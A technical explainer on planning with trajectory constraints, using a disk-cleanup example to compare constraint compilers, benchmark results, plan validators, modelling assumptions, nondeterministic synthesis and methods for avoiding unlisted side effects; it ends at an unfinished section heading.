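A constraint can make the search easier as well as harder. With the two constraints compiled in, the disk model has 15 reachable states instead of 40. Five of these satisfy the goal, and no file has been lost in any of them. The heuristic also becomes more accurate. If the planner only discards bad states, the estimate in the initial state is one action, because the simplified problem still allows the planner to delete the report immediately. In the compiled problem, the estimate is four actions (notify, load the tape, archive and delete), which is the length of the shortest plan.

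### Lifted compilation, and checking one step late

TCORE has to ground the problem before it can regress anything, and grounding can take a lot of computation. An action with k parameters in a problem with n objects can have up to nᵏ grounded versions. In a toy-block world described by Mantenoglou and colleagues, one action picks up two stacked blocks at once. Grounding creates a copy of this action for every ordered pair of blocks, so 100 blocks produce 9,900 copies.

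LiftedTCORE avoids this by regressing through the action description itself, with its variables still in place. For delete(f) and the rule about the report, it produces

(on-disk(report) ∧ f ≠ report) ∨ archived(report).

A single description of delete(f) replaces the separate copies. It includes a test for whether f is the report and a condition that matters only if it is.

The Lifted Constraint Compiler (LCC), by the same authors, does not use regression. It adds the same conditions to every action, and these conditions concern the state before the action. In the disk example, every action requires that each file is on the disk or the tape, and that if space is free, seen-notified is true. The initial state meets these conditions, so the planner can apply delete(report) even though the file is not archived. The next state does not meet them, so no action is available there.

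The planner therefore detects a violation one step late, and it would never check the last state of a plan. To check that state, LCC adds an action, fin, that has the same conditions as the other actions. Its effect is an atom called end, which the goal requires and which prevents any further action. A valid plan for the disk is now notify, load-tape, archive(report), delete(report), fin. After delete(report) alone, the planner cannot apply fin, so it cannot reach the goal.

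The delay affects only the search, because LCC never allows a plan that contains a violation to finish. Someone who executes the plan leaves out fin. But the planner may explore states that TCORE would never generate, and in the disk example the heuristic is also less accurate. The heuristic uses a simplified problem in which actions never make anything false, so the report is still on the disk after its deletion and the conditions on fin still seem to be met. It estimates two actions, while the shortest plan has five.

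In return, compilation is very fast. LCC goes through the constraints once to build its conditions and then attaches them to each action, so its running time is linear in the number of constraints and actions. LiftedTCORE considers every pair of action and constraint, and its running time is polynomial as long as the formulas do not nest quantifiers too deeply.

### The worst case

Deciding whether a grounded classical problem has a plan is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a program can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input and no limit on time. A problem with n atoms has up to 2ⁿ states, and its shortest plan can be exponentially long. Polynomial memory is still enough, because a procedure can explore a plan one action at a time without storing the whole plan.

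Deciding whether a plan exists is still PSPACE-complete with an LTLf goal. The decision procedure must also track which parts of the formula are outstanding, but this takes only polynomial memory. Practical planners do not follow this procedure, and one that first builds the full deterministic automaton can run out of memory before the search begins. TCORE avoids this problem for the five operators it supports, because each constraint needs at most one monitoring atom.

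The way a compiler writes its conditions also affects how many actions the planner has to handle. Fast Downward, a widely used planning system, rewrites preconditions as lists of alternatives and makes a separate copy of the action for each alternative. The precondition "(A or B) and (C or D)" yields four copies. If m constraints each contribute d alternatives, there can be dᵐ copies, or more than a million for 20 constraints with two alternatives each.

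Zaman and Neary measured this effect in robot planners that generate new objects, such as grasps and paths, during the search. Their compiler, SAM-TD, combines automata with regression but leaves forbidden actions available. If the planner uses one, an atom named Valid becomes false. The goal requires this atom and no action can restore it, so the heuristic returns an infinite distance and the planner abandons the branch. Zaman and Neary compared SAM-TD with a variant that blocks the same actions through preconditions. In two robot environments, the variant ran out of planning time with only a few constraints. In a third, it exhausted 3 GiB of memory at 15 constraints, before the planner had started.

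### What the benchmarks show

Bonassi and colleagues needed problems with hard constraints for their 2021 evaluation, but the untimed constraints in the competition problems they used were all preferences. They ran several planners on those problems and chose up to five plans per problem, favoring plans that satisfied many preferences. They then turned the satisfied preferences into hard constraints. This gave 416 problems across five domains, and each problem had at least one known solution. Every system had 30 minutes and 8 GB of memory per problem. The planner LAMA solved the output of all three compilers.

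| Domain (problems) | TCORE | Exponential LTL | OPTIC | MIPS-XXL | SGPlan | Polynomial LTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rover (94) | 92 | 35 | 33 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| TPP (98) | 22 | 58 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trucks (79) | 78 | 41 | 67 | 29 | 35 | 0 |
| Openstack (90) | 88 | 78 | 89 | 89 | 0 | 10 |
| Storage (55) | 31 | 23 | 30 | 13 | 14 | 8 |
| Total (416) | 311 | 235 | 228 | 143 | 50 | 19 |

"Exponential LTL" is Baier and McIlraith's automaton translation, and "polynomial LTL" is Torres and Baier's. TCORE solved about 75 percent of the problems and the next best system 56 percent, but TCORE's lead depends on the domain. In TPP, where trucks buy goods at markets, it often failed to finish grounding, and the automaton translation solved more than twice as many problems. OPTIC was usually faster than TCORE on problems both could solve, because it spends no time on compilation. The planners with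 built-in support did worst on constraints that require something to happen, and better on those that only forbid things.

Mantenoglou and colleagues designed their 2025 benchmark to make grounding difficult. They took seven domains from the latest planning competition and generated 40 problems in each, half of them with quantifiers in the constraints. For each problem, a generator found an optimal plan for the unconstrained version, then chose constraints that ruled out that plan but left the problem solvable. In one example, a robot slides across a board until it hits something, and can reach its target in two moves. When a constraint forbids the square below the target, the shortest plan takes four moves.

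Of these 280 problems, LAMA solved 246 with LCC, 245 with TCORE, 238 with LiftedTCORE and 158 with LTL-C, which is Baier and McIlraith's translation. LTL-C could not run on 80 of the problems because two of the domains use a feature it does not support, and this accounts for most of its shortfall. On the other 200, LAMA solved 158 with LTL-C, 173 with both LCC and TCORE, and 165 with LiftedTCORE.

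The compiled problems differ far more in size than the results do. On the problems without quantifiers, TCORE's output had on average about 21,000 actions and 95,000 effects and took 4.5 seconds to produce. LiftedTCORE's had 7 actions and 58 effects, LCC's had 8 and 63, and both took a few hundredths of a second or less. The smaller output and faster compilation did not lead to more solved problems, because LAMA grounds whatever it receives. A planner that works without grounding might benefit more, but such planners still have limited support for the complex conditions these compilers produce.

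LCC's late check led to many more expanded states in some domains. In the quantum-circuit problems with quantifiers, LAMA expanded about 408,000 states on average with LCC and 224 with LiftedTCORE. But in the labyrinth domain, LCC required fewer expansions than either version of TCORE. LAMA solved 234 problems with both lifted compilers, and planning was more efficient with LiftedTCORE in 161 of them.

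The ranking reverses when there are many constraints. Mantenoglou and colleagues' counts by type add up to 140 constraints for the 140 problems without quantifiers, and the same for the problems with quantifiers, so the average problem has one. The 2021 benchmark includes problems with hundreds of constraints. All four compilers ran on three of its domains, which have 271 problems in total. TCORE solved 194 of these, LTL-C 137, LCC 49 and LiftedTCORE 39. A lifted compiler has to put the conditions for every constraint into the same few action descriptions, which become huge. TCORE spreads them over thousands of grounded actions, each of which affects only a few constraints.

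In a test from August 2026, Zaman and Neary took two tasks each from Openstacks, Rovers and Storage and enforced the first k constraints at five values of k, up to 128 in Storage. Each of the resulting 30 instances had a limit of 180 seconds and 3 GiB. SAM-TD, TCORE, Baier and McIlraith's translation and Plan4Past, a compiler for pure-past logic, led to solutions for all 30. LCC and LiftedTCORE led to solutions for 22 each, but for no Storage instance with more than one constraint. Torres and Baier's translation led to solutions for 15. On the 11 instances that every method solved, LCC was the fastest, with an average of 1.15 seconds, compared with 1.88 for SAM-TD and 2.16 for TCORE. Six tasks and one timing run per instance are a narrow basis for comparing speeds, but the failures of the lifted compilers match the earlier result.

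Zaman and Neary also replayed every returned plan against the original task and formulas, without relying on the compiled atoms. All 179 plans passed. This test can detect errors in the compiler's code, which a proof about the algorithm does not rule out.

### When a violation has become unavoidable

Blocking the action that would break a constraint does not guarantee that the planner can still reach its goal. Suppose there is only one tape, and the disk model also has an action that sends the tape away permanently. If the planner takes that action before archiving anything, both files are still on the disk and no constraint has been broken. But the only way left to free space is to delete a file that has no copy, which the constraint forbids. The planner can still try other actions, such as sending the notice, but none of them will make the goal reachable.

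In *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (2022), Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues study how a planner can recognize such states early. An avoid condition is a formula that must be false in every state of the plan, so it amounts to an always constraint on the formula's negation. Their method extends the traps used in ordinary planning, which are sets of states that contain no goal state and that no action can leave. The extended trap may contain a goal state if the avoid condition is true there, and an action may lead out of it if the avoid condition is true just before or just after that action. From any state in such a trap, the planner cannot reach the goal without making the avoid condition true at some point.

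In the disk example, a trap is formed by the states where the tape is gone, neither file is archived and there is no free space. Sending the notice keeps the planner in the trap. Deleting a file takes it out, but immediately into a state where that file is lost.

The planner can find traps before or during the search. Before the search, it can start with all combinations of, say, two facts and remove those that fail the requirements until the rest form a trap. During the search, when it has explored a group of states and found no way out, it can learn a trap by looking for the few facts responsible and dropping the others. For example, from a dead end on the disk where no notice has gone out, it could learn the trap above, which doesn't involve notified. It can then skip the otherwise identical state where a notice has gone out.

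Steinmetz and colleagues tested this on 573 solvable and 290 unsolvable problems. Some came from existing domains with an avoid condition hidden in the actions, and others were transport problems that forbid certain combinations of roads. The baseline was a simple version of the planner that discarded only states in which the avoid condition was already true. When any valid plan was acceptable, the baseline solved 271 of the 573 solvable problems, and the version that combined both ways of finding traps solved 279.

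The gap was much larger on the unsolvable problems. The simple version proved 83 of the 290 unsolvable, while the combined version proved 139 and visited about 216 times fewer states on average. Without such a proof, a user whose planner returns nothing may not know whether the constraint rules out every plan or the planner ran out of time.

Compilation did poorly in the same tests. One compilation added the negated avoid condition to every precondition and to the goal, as LCC does for an always constraint. It solved only 43 of the 573 solvable problems, mainly because of the growth during grounding. The best of the three compilations solved 152. TCORE was not among them, so the results do not show how regression would have compared.

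The benefit also depends on the domain. In three domains (assembling refrigerators, scheduling production and loading trucks), a violation never becomes unavoidable before it happens. Looking for traps still reduced the search slightly in the truck problems, because it also found states from which the goal was unreachable anyway. In the refrigerator and scheduling problems, it only added work.

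## Why does the guarantee hold in a closed domain, and when does it fail?

The compiled disk problem has 15 reachable states, and in all of them each file is on the disk or the tape. This is a fact about the model, and it guarantees that the real trajectory satisfies the constraint only if the model is right and some component executes the plan as written.

Camacho, Bienvenu and McIlraith (2018), in *Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures*, write a whole planning problem as one formula of this kind:

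(initial state ∧ effects) → (preconditions ∧ goal).

The left side says that the world must start in the described state and respond to each action with the listed effects. The goal and any trajectory constraint belong on the right side, because they describe what the planner has to achieve if the world behaves this way.

The proof is by induction. Before the plan starts, the real situation matches s₀. If it matches sᵢ and the next action has exactly its listed effects, it also matches sᵢ₊₁. The real and planned trajectories therefore agree at every step. A constraint depends only on the atoms in those states, so it is true of both trajectories or of neither.

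### The assumptions

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, listed the usual assumptions of classical planning when they tried to build a rule against causing harm into a planner. One of their examples was a program that frees disk space by deleting irreplaceable files without copying them to tape. For the real trajectory to match the modelled one, four things have to be true:

- **Known initial state.** Every atom has the value that the problem file gives it.
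- **Correct and complete effects.** Each action changes the atoms in its description and no others.
- **No other cause of change.** Nothing happens on the disk except the plan's own actions.
- **Deterministic execution.** Each action takes place in one indivisible step and always has the same result in the same state.

Even if the trajectories match, two more assumptions determine whether the constraint protects what the user cares about:

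- **Complete vocabulary.** The model has an atom for everything the user wants to protect.
- **Shared meaning.** Each atom means what the user thinks it means.

*An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, 2022) gives an example of a misunderstood atom. A model may have a predicate called "small", but the user may not know how small an object has to be for the predicate to apply.

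The guarantee also depends on actions being indivisible. Suppose the real archive command moves a file by erasing it from the disk and then writing it to the tape. For a moment the file is in neither place. An "always" constraint applies only to the states between actions, so the planner never checks that moment, even though a power cut then would destroy the file.

In a closed domain, the model lists every object, atom, action and effect. A board game is closed because its rules define what can happen, but a real disk has no such rules, so someone has to find everything that matters and write it down.

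### Why a stronger search does not weaken the constraint

The domain and problem files fix the set of valid plans before the search begins. A faster planner, or one that can look thousands of steps ahead, may find plans that a weaker one misses, but it chooses from the same set.

No sequence of modelled actions can avoid the constraint check, because the same formulas determine what an action does and whether a constraint forbids it. Reiter's successor-state axioms define an atom's next value from its current value and the action's effects, and TCORE uses the same rule to regress constraints. De Giacomo and Vardi's *Synthesis for LTL and LDL on Finite Traces* translates these axioms into LTLf.

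Suppose a planner looks for an unusual way to free space, such as overwriting the report with an empty file. This works in the model only if some action has space-free as an effect. The report disappears in the model only if an action also makes exists(report) false. TCORE computes the action's new preconditions from that effect. If an effect is missing from the model, the constraint cannot block it, but the planner cannot use it to reach the goal either.

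This applies to hard constraints, but with a preference, the strength of the search can matter. A weak planner might find only the four-step plan that archives the report, while a stronger one also finds the higher-scoring two-step plan that destroys it.

A stronger search can also make an error in the model more harmful. Suppose someone adds an action purge(f), which wipes a file, and lists the effect space-free but omits that exists(f) becomes false. "Notify, purge(report)" is then a valid plan with two actions, while every plan that archives a file first needs four. A planner that looks for the shortest plan will choose purge because its description is incomplete, whereas one that stops at the first valid plan might return a safe one.

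### Checking a plan without trusting the planner

Someone who receives a plan can check it without knowing how the planner found it. A plan validator tests whether a proposed plan solves a given problem. It starts from the initial state and, for each action in turn, checks the preconditions and applies the effects. If the plan is "load-tape, archive(report), delete(report), notify", the validator rejects it at the third action, because space-free becomes true before notified has ever been true.

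Validating a plan is much easier than finding one. The validator follows a single trajectory, so it never has to choose between actions, and its work grows roughly with the length of the plan. The plan could come from a search program, a person or a random generator.

The best-known validator is VAL. Howey, Long and Fox first developed it for the third International Planning Competition, where it checked several thousand plans, and they also used it on plans that people had written for space operations (*VAL*, 2004). According to King's College London's *VAL is 'The Automatic Validation Tool For PDDL, including PDDL3 and PDDL+'*, it supports trajectory constraints and PDDL+, an extension for processes and events.

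Howey and colleagues recommend validating plans even from planners with a soundness proof, because the proof relies on one interpretation of the language. PDDL3's hold-after operator, for example, has been interpreted in different ways. Suppose a truck has to be at the depot after step 20, and a plan brings it there at step 25 and sends it away again at step 26. The plan is valid under De Giacomo and Vardi's translation into LTLf, which requires the truck to be there in at least one state after step 20, but invalid under Gerevini and Long's original definition, which requires it to be there at the end. Two planners could therefore each be sound under a different definition, and only one of them could return this plan.

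Quantities that change continuously make validation harder. Howey and colleagues give the example of the condition t⁴ − 3t + 1 > 0, which must hold for all t between 0 and 3. The expression equals 1 at the start and 73 at the end, but at t = 0.5 it is about −0.44. A validator that checked only the end points would accept a plan that breaks the condition between them. VAL therefore has to find where the expression crosses zero, and Howey and colleagues restrict the conditions a user can write to kinds that make this possible.

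Validators have bugs too. In *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) found that VAL could confuse the atoms (P OA OB) and (P O AOB), which have the same letters in the same order. They used this bug to construct invalid plans that VAL accepted. VAL also sometimes rejected valid plans containing an action without preconditions, such as notify or load-tape in the disk example. None of the standard competition problems had revealed these errors.

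Abdulaziz and Lammich therefore wrote their own validator in Isabelle/HOL, a program for constructing and checking mathematical proofs. They proved that it accepts a plan if and only if the problem is well formed and the plan is valid under their definition of PDDL. The definition of a valid plan takes 50 lines, compared with 224 in VAL, so a person can check it more easily. The proof does not cover the parts that read the PDDL file and display the result.

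The validator's listed features also do not include trajectory constraints. A user could compile the constraints away first, and for the disk the compiled problem is simple enough for this validator. But the user would then have to trust the compiler too. The validator would confirm only that a plan solves the compiled problem. To conclude that the plan satisfies the original constraint, the user would also have to rely on the proof about the compiler and on the compiler being implemented correctly.

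A validator cannot confirm that no plan exists, because it has no plan to execute. This matters when a planner reports that a constraint rules out every plan, since the user may respond by dropping the constraint. The planner can support its report with a certificate, which is evidence that a separate program checks. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) describes a checker of this kind for problems with time. Its users still have to trust the program that grounds the problem, the PDDL parser, Isabelle's core, the code generator, the compiler and the hardware. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025) describes certificates that a plan has the lowest possible cost, with a verifier that runs in polynomial time.

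The same separation works during execution. In *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026), language models propose steps, and a separate runtime calls an action only if the action's preconditions are true in the runtime's record of the current state. Under three stated conditions, every execution that reaches the goal corresponds to a valid plan, whatever the language models propose.

But a validator reads the same domain file as the planner. If the file omits an effect, as with purge(f), neither program accounts for it and the validator accepts the plan. *SafeInferCom* (2026) uses a PDDL validator to check robot plans while a model is still generating them, so it limits its guarantee to the task description it receives.

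### Four failures on the disk

The plan "notify, load-tape, archive(report), delete(report)" satisfies both constraints in the model, so VAL would accept it. Each row of the table describes a case where one assumption fails and the others hold.

| What happens | The model's final state includes | In the world | Broken assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tape is unreadable | archived(report) | No usable copy of the report is left | Deterministic execution |
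| The photo is a link to data inside the report | exists(photo) | The photo disappears along with the report | Complete effects |
| Another process deletes the photo | exists(photo) | The photo is gone and has no copy | No other cause of change |
| Colleagues share the tape | archived(report) | The copy is intact, and the colleagues can read it | Complete vocabulary |

Archiving works only if the tape is undamaged, has enough room, and sits in a drive with clean heads and a connected cable. The model's author could add each of these as a precondition, but in practice nobody can list every condition that an ordinary action needs in order to succeed. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, called this the qualification problem in papers after 1969.

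A better remedy is for the program to read the tape back after copying and delete the report only if the two versions match. This catches damaged tapes, full tapes and loose cables without a separate precondition for each. Planning researchers have used this kind of check, called execution monitoring, since the 1970s. It protects the report only if the check is reliable and the tape stays readable afterwards.

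In the linked photo case, the trouble comes from the rule that every atom an action does not mention keeps its value. The rule addresses the frame problem, which McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969: a logical description of an action has to state both what changes and what stays the same. The disk has six grounded actions and seven atoms, which makes 42 pairs, and the action sets the atom's value in only eight of them. Without a general rule, the other 34 pairs would each need their own statement.

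The rule saves this work, but the planner then ignores any effect that the author forgot. Indirect effects are especially easy to forget, and describing them is called the ramification problem. Weld and Etzioni avoided it by requiring the author to list every change an action makes, including those that follow logically from others. For example, if an action moves block A off block B, its description has to include both that A is no longer on B and that B is now clear.

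In the disk example, the author could add an atom link(g, f) and a conditional effect so that deleting f also removes every file g that links to it. TCORE would then block delete(report) unless the photo is on tape or does not link to the report. A plan that deletes the report would have to archive both files first. The constraint would not change, but the author would have to know that links exist.

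The guarantee can fail when a process outside the plan changes the state. Suppose a cleanup script deletes the photo while the tape is loading. The real trajectory then violates the "always" constraint, which applies to every state regardless of what caused it. An outside process can also make the plan's own actions harmful. If one erases the tape just before delete(report), the deletion destroys the last copy. Languages such as PDDL+ can describe events outside the planner's control, so the author could include the script in the model, but the author can't include events they don't know about.

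In the shared tape example, every atom in the model is correct and the real trajectory satisfies both constraints, but people who should not read the report can still read it. The user cannot simply add a rule against this, because the model has no atom for who can read a file. Klassen and colleagues make the general point that when a model lacks the vocabulary to describe a harm, even a user who foresees the harm cannot directly make avoiding it part of the goal.

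### Planning against every listed outcome

The guarantee can still be proved when some of these assumptions are relaxed. If the author knows that copying may fail, the model can list two outcomes for archive(f), one in which the tape has a readable copy afterwards and one in which it does not. The planner then has to return a strategy, which chooses each action according to what has happened so far.

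In 2015, De Giacomo and Vardi studied this problem for LTLf formulas. They treat it as a game. The agent controls the actions, the environment controls all the other atoms, and a winning strategy satisfies the formula however the environment plays within its rules. The method has three steps:

1. Translate the formula into a nondeterministic automaton.
2. Convert this into a deterministic one.
3. Work backwards from the accepting states, repeatedly adding every state in which the agent has a choice that leads into the set whatever the environment does.

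If the initial state ends up in the set, a winning strategy exists.

For the disk, the accepting states are those where space is free and no constraint has been broken. The states one step back, where the notice has gone out and a file is safely on tape, are also winning, because deleting that file frees space without breaking a constraint. The state where the tape is loaded but nothing is archived never joins the winning set. Every attempt to archive a file from there could fail, so no strategy is certain to free space without losing a file.

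If the tape drive fails at most once, the copy after a failure is certain to succeed, so the initial state does enter the set. The strategy is to send the notice, load the tape, archive the report, archive it again if the first copy failed, and then delete it, which takes at most five actions. Without the limit on failures, a program could still retry until a copy succeeded and would never break either constraint, but it might never free any space.

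Providing the guarantee can take a lot of computation in the worst case. Classical planning is PSPACE-complete. Planning with nondeterministic effects and an ordinary goal is EXPTIME-complete, so it takes exponential time in the worst case. With arbitrary LTLf goals or constraints, the same problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, which means doubly exponential time. Translating the formula to an automaton and making that automaton deterministic can each cause exponential growth. An ordinary goal avoids the second step because its automaton is already deterministic. Practical performance is better than these bounds suggest, and *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* says the finite-trace approach has produced tools that scale better than any earlier ones for this kind of game.

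The disk strategy also requires the program to observe whether each copy succeeded. *LTLf and LDLf Synthesis Under Partial Observability* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2016) drops the requirement that the agent can observe every atom and shows that the synthesis problem remains 2EXPTIME-complete. But a task that is solvable with full observability may have no solution without it. If the program cannot test the tape, it cannot determine whether deleting the report is safe.

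Many tasks are impossible against an environment that always makes the worst move, so users add assumptions about it, which must be written carefully. Camacho and colleagues describe a robot vacuum cleaner that has to clean two rooms but must not vacuum a room while the cat is in it. The cat might stay in a dirty room forever, so they add the assumption that it leaves each room at some point. If the goal is written as "if the assumption is true, the robot succeeds", the robot can satisfy it absurdly by stopping at the first step. The cat has not had time to leave both rooms by then, so the assumption is false and the conditional is true.

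One remedy is to judge the assumption over an infinite future and the robot's task over the finite part in which it acts, so that stopping early doesn't make the assumption false. The user also has to choose an assumption that the environment can satisfy. *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (2018) includes this requirement in its definition of an assumption, and checking it for LTLf formulas is 2EXPTIME-complete.

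*LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* (De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu, 2023) addresses cases where no winning strategy exists. Its best-effort strategies guarantee success where that is possible and otherwise do as well as they can. Such a strategy may risk violating a safety constraint if the constraint and the goal form a single formula. Suppose the only way to free space is an action that moves the report to tape in one step and sometimes destroys it. Doing nothing always fails, while moving the report succeeds for some reactions of the environment. A best-effort strategy has to take the risk, because the formula is equally false whether the disk stays full or the report is lost. To prevent this, the user would have to enforce the constraint separately from the goal.

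All these methods still start from a list of possible environment reactions. *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) defines a domain with a finite set of these reactions and defines the next state only for reactions in that set. The disk strategy can handle a failed copy because the domain's author listed that outcome. If the drive writes last week's version of the report, and the program's test only checks that the tape is readable, the result looks like a successful copy. The strategy then deletes the only current version.

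## Can a constraint forbid a harm that nobody listed?

The disk's user foresaw two harms, lost files and late warnings, and wrote a constraint for each. A user who has to foresee every harm will miss some, just as the author of the tape drive's model didn't foresee that the drive might write last week's version of a file. Researchers have therefore looked for rules that protect things without listing them. Such a rule may require the planner to leave existing conditions unchanged, or it may penalize change in general.

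### Leaving conditions as they were

Weld and Etzioni took their title from Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law, under which a robot may not injure a human being. They proposed two kinds of constraint that compare later states with the initial one, and did not try to define injury. Let C be a formula with variables. An instance of C is the same formula with its variables replaced by named objects.

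- dont-disturb(C) requires every instance of C that is true in s₀ to be true in s₁, …, sₙ as well.
- restore(C) requires every instance of C that is true in s₀ to be true in sₙ, unless the goal itself implies that it is false.

"The First Law of Robotics" illustrates dont-disturb with files that have no copy on tape, so the example applies directly to the disk as dont-disturb(on-disk(f) ∨ archived(f)). It illustrates restore with compressed files. A program that searches old mail may uncompress the files to read them, as long as it compresses them again before it finishes.

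A dont-disturb constraint overrides the goal, so if the program can free space only by deleting a file that has no copy, it should refuse the request. The goal overrides a restore constraint, so the program does its job even if it has to leave a file uncompressed.

Dont-disturb and "always" differ when something is wrong from the start. Suppose the photo is already lost when the program begins. The "always" constraint is then false in s₀, so no plan can satisfy it. The dont-disturb constraint doesn't apply to the photo and protects only the report, so "load-tape, archive(report), delete(report)" is still valid. Weld and Etzioni's example is a user named Gore whose files should stay unreadable to others. If one is already readable, dont-disturb doesn't require the program to fix it.

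For the same reason, dont-disturb constraints can never contradict each other. An empty plan satisfies any number of them. But no algorithm can decide in every case whether a set of ordinary constraints in first-order logic is consistent.

A PDDL3 user can get the effect of dont-disturb by writing a separate "always" constraint for each instance that is true at the start. Both versions protect only what is true in the initial state, so a plan could fetch a copy of the lost photo and later erase that copy without violating either.

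### Four ways to repair a plan

Weld and Etzioni's planner builds a plan by adding actions that achieve the goal or another action's preconditions. Before it adds an action, it compares each of the action's effects with each constraint and computes the condition under which the effect would violate that constraint. For delete(report), the condition is that the report is not on tape. If a violation is possible, the planner must choose one of four repairs.

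| Repair | What the planner does | For delete(report) |
|---|---|---|
| Disavow | Adds the action, because its effect was already true in the initial state | Not available, since the report is on the disk at the start |
| Confront | Adds the action and prevents the condition that triggers a conditional effect | Not available, since deletion always removes the file |
| Evade | Adds the action and makes sure the constraint is still true afterwards | Archives the report first |
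| Refuse | Rejects the action and looks for another way | Looks for other ways to free space |

Confronting would help if the photo were a link to data inside the report and the model included that link. Deleting the report would then remove the photo only while the link existed, so the planner could first replace the link with a real copy. To evade, the planner uses regression, as TCORE does, and derives the same requirement that the report be on tape before it is deleted.

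Each check is fast, and its running time grows with the number of effects times the size of the constraint. The impact on the overall search is harder to predict, because refusing actions leaves fewer plans to examine but may force the planner to look for much longer ones.

For restore, the planner works in two phases. It first finds a plan for the goal without considering tidiness, then adds a cleanup goal for each mess and tries to extend the plan. It drops any cleanup goal it cannot achieve and goes on to the next. This can leave an avoidable mess, because the first phase may pick an action whose traces cannot be removed when another action would have left none. Weld and Etzioni did not meet this problem in the cases they investigated, partly, they say, because most actions in software and kitchens are reversible. In the disk model, however, there is no action for taking the tape out,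 so the planner will fail to tidy up if the user wants the tape drive left empty.

Weld and Etzioni were not sure that dont-disturb and restore were the right way to represent harm. They also did not know how to limit the use of resources that a goal legitimately consumes, since finding the plan that uses the least may mean examining every plan. They considered agents that would stop people from harming themselves, but expected users to find this annoying and warned that such an agent might spend all its time looking for dangers.

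They considered the most important question to be how to drop the assumptions of a static world and complete information. Their definition of dont-disturb shows why this is hard. It protects an instance of C only if the description of the initial state implies that the instance is true. If the description omits whether a folder contains a file, it does not imply that the file is there, so the constraint, read literally, allows the program to delete the folder.

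### Penalties on change

A penalty on change removes the need to choose a formula C, which dont-disturb still requires. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) defines a side effect as any change to the state that is not explicitly part of the goal. The simplest version of its method searches for a plan that achieves the goal and changes as few other atoms as possible between the first state and the last.

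In the disk example, this version wrongly picks the plan that deletes the report without archiving it, because it minimizes change. The goal is space-free, so that atom doesn't count. The plan "delete(report)" changes one other atom, because the report is no longer on the disk. The plan "load-tape, archive(report), delete(report)" changes three, because the report is off the disk, the tape is loaded, and the report is archived.

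Giving each atom its own weight does not help, because every atom that the destructive plan changes also changes under the careful plan, so the destructive plan's penalty can never be higher. The harm lies in the combination of two facts, that the file is not on the disk and not on the tape. Klassen and colleagues' general definition allows any measure of distance between states, including one that penalizes this combination, but then someone has to name the harm.

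The count also compares only the first and last states, so, like an ordinary goal, it does not detect the loss of a file that is restored before the plan ends.

### Keeping options open for others

Klassen and colleagues therefore consider how a plan's changes affect other agents, rather than how many changes it makes. These agents are the people, robots or programs that will use the same environment afterwards. In one version, the planner receives a weighted list of goals that these agents might have, all of which are reachable at the start. A plan's penalty is the total weight of the goals that executing it makes unreachable.

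Suppose a colleague can use the same four actions on the disk, and the list has one goal for each of the seven atoms, which is to make that atom true. After delete(report), the colleague cannot achieve the goals of having the report on the disk and having it on tape. After the careful plan, the colleague cannot achieve only the first of these. With equal weights, the careful plan now scores better because it rules out one goal instead of two, although nobody wrote a rule about lost files.

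Which plan wins depends on which goals are listed. If we add seven goals, one for making each atom false, the careful plan also blocks the goals of an empty tape drive and a tape without the report. Both plans block the goal of a full disk. The destructive plan then wins because it blocks three goals and the careful plan blocks four. Klassen and colleagues suggest weighting each goal by the probability that the next agent will have it. Few people need the report to be absent from the tape, so realistic weights would probably favor the careful plan again, but someone has to estimate them.

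Other agents may also have fixed routines, and a plan can break these without putting their goals out of reach. A third version therefore counts the routines that stop working. In the researchers' example, a truck that leaks oil has to drive across a grid to a factory, and animals cannot enter any square it has touched. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. The direct route blocks all three goals. The truck can clean up to three squares, and a plan that uses this ability leaves the tree and the fountain reachable, but not the wood. The raccoon still has to change its planned path, so this plan blocks one goal but breaks two routines.

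The planner finds such plans by compilation, in much the same way as with "collect" and "forgo" actions for preferences. Once the plan reaches its goal, a special action ends the ordinary part. The planner then has to settle each item on its list with either a free action or a costly one:

- For a changed atom, the free action requires the atom to have its initial value. The costly action requires a different value and costs 1.
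- For a routine, the free action requires that some last part of the routine would still reach its goal from the current state. The planner computes this condition by regression. The costly action has the weight of the routine as its cost.
- For another agent's goal, the planner first stores a copy of the state. It then searches for actions by which that agent could reach the goal, and resets the state before turning to the next one. The free action requires success, and the costly action has the goal's weight as its cost.

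A plan with the lowest total cost therefore has the fewest side effects of the chosen kind, or the lowest weighted sum of them. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) proves this for all three versions.

They tested the method on the truck problem and on adapted versions of three competition domains, in which the agents are aircraft, painting robots or warehouse hoists. The totals below cover ten problems and leave out two larger copies of one of them. All weights were 1.

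| What the planner minimized | Atoms changed | Routines broken (of 52) | Goals blocked (of 27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the usual search | 77 | 40 | 6 |
| Changed atoms | 50 | 33 | 4 |
| Broken routines | not reported | 11 | not reported |
| Blocked goals | not reported | not reported | 1 |

Changing fewer atoms did little to help the other agents. In one of the painting problems it made things worse, because the planner changed two atoms instead of six but blocked a goal that was still achievable after the ordinary plan. Planning for the other agents' goals or routines directly worked much better. Klassen and colleagues caution that the size of these effects depends heavily on the domains.

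Ordinary planning took about half a second per problem. Each of the three versions took at least ten times as long, and protecting other agents' goals took between 14 and 97 seconds. Irrelevant objects also added time. When the researchers added two duplicates of every object in a warehouse problem, compilation time rose from about 1 second to about 50, mainly because their program grounds everything first.

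The method assumes that other agents act only after the plan is finished, and it considers only what they can do next, not a longer series of tasks. It also protects only the goals on the list. Klassen and colleagues warn that a robot could disrupt other goals more to preserve the listed ones, and that someone could reverse the method to restrict what others can do.

### Goals for a model that someone else built

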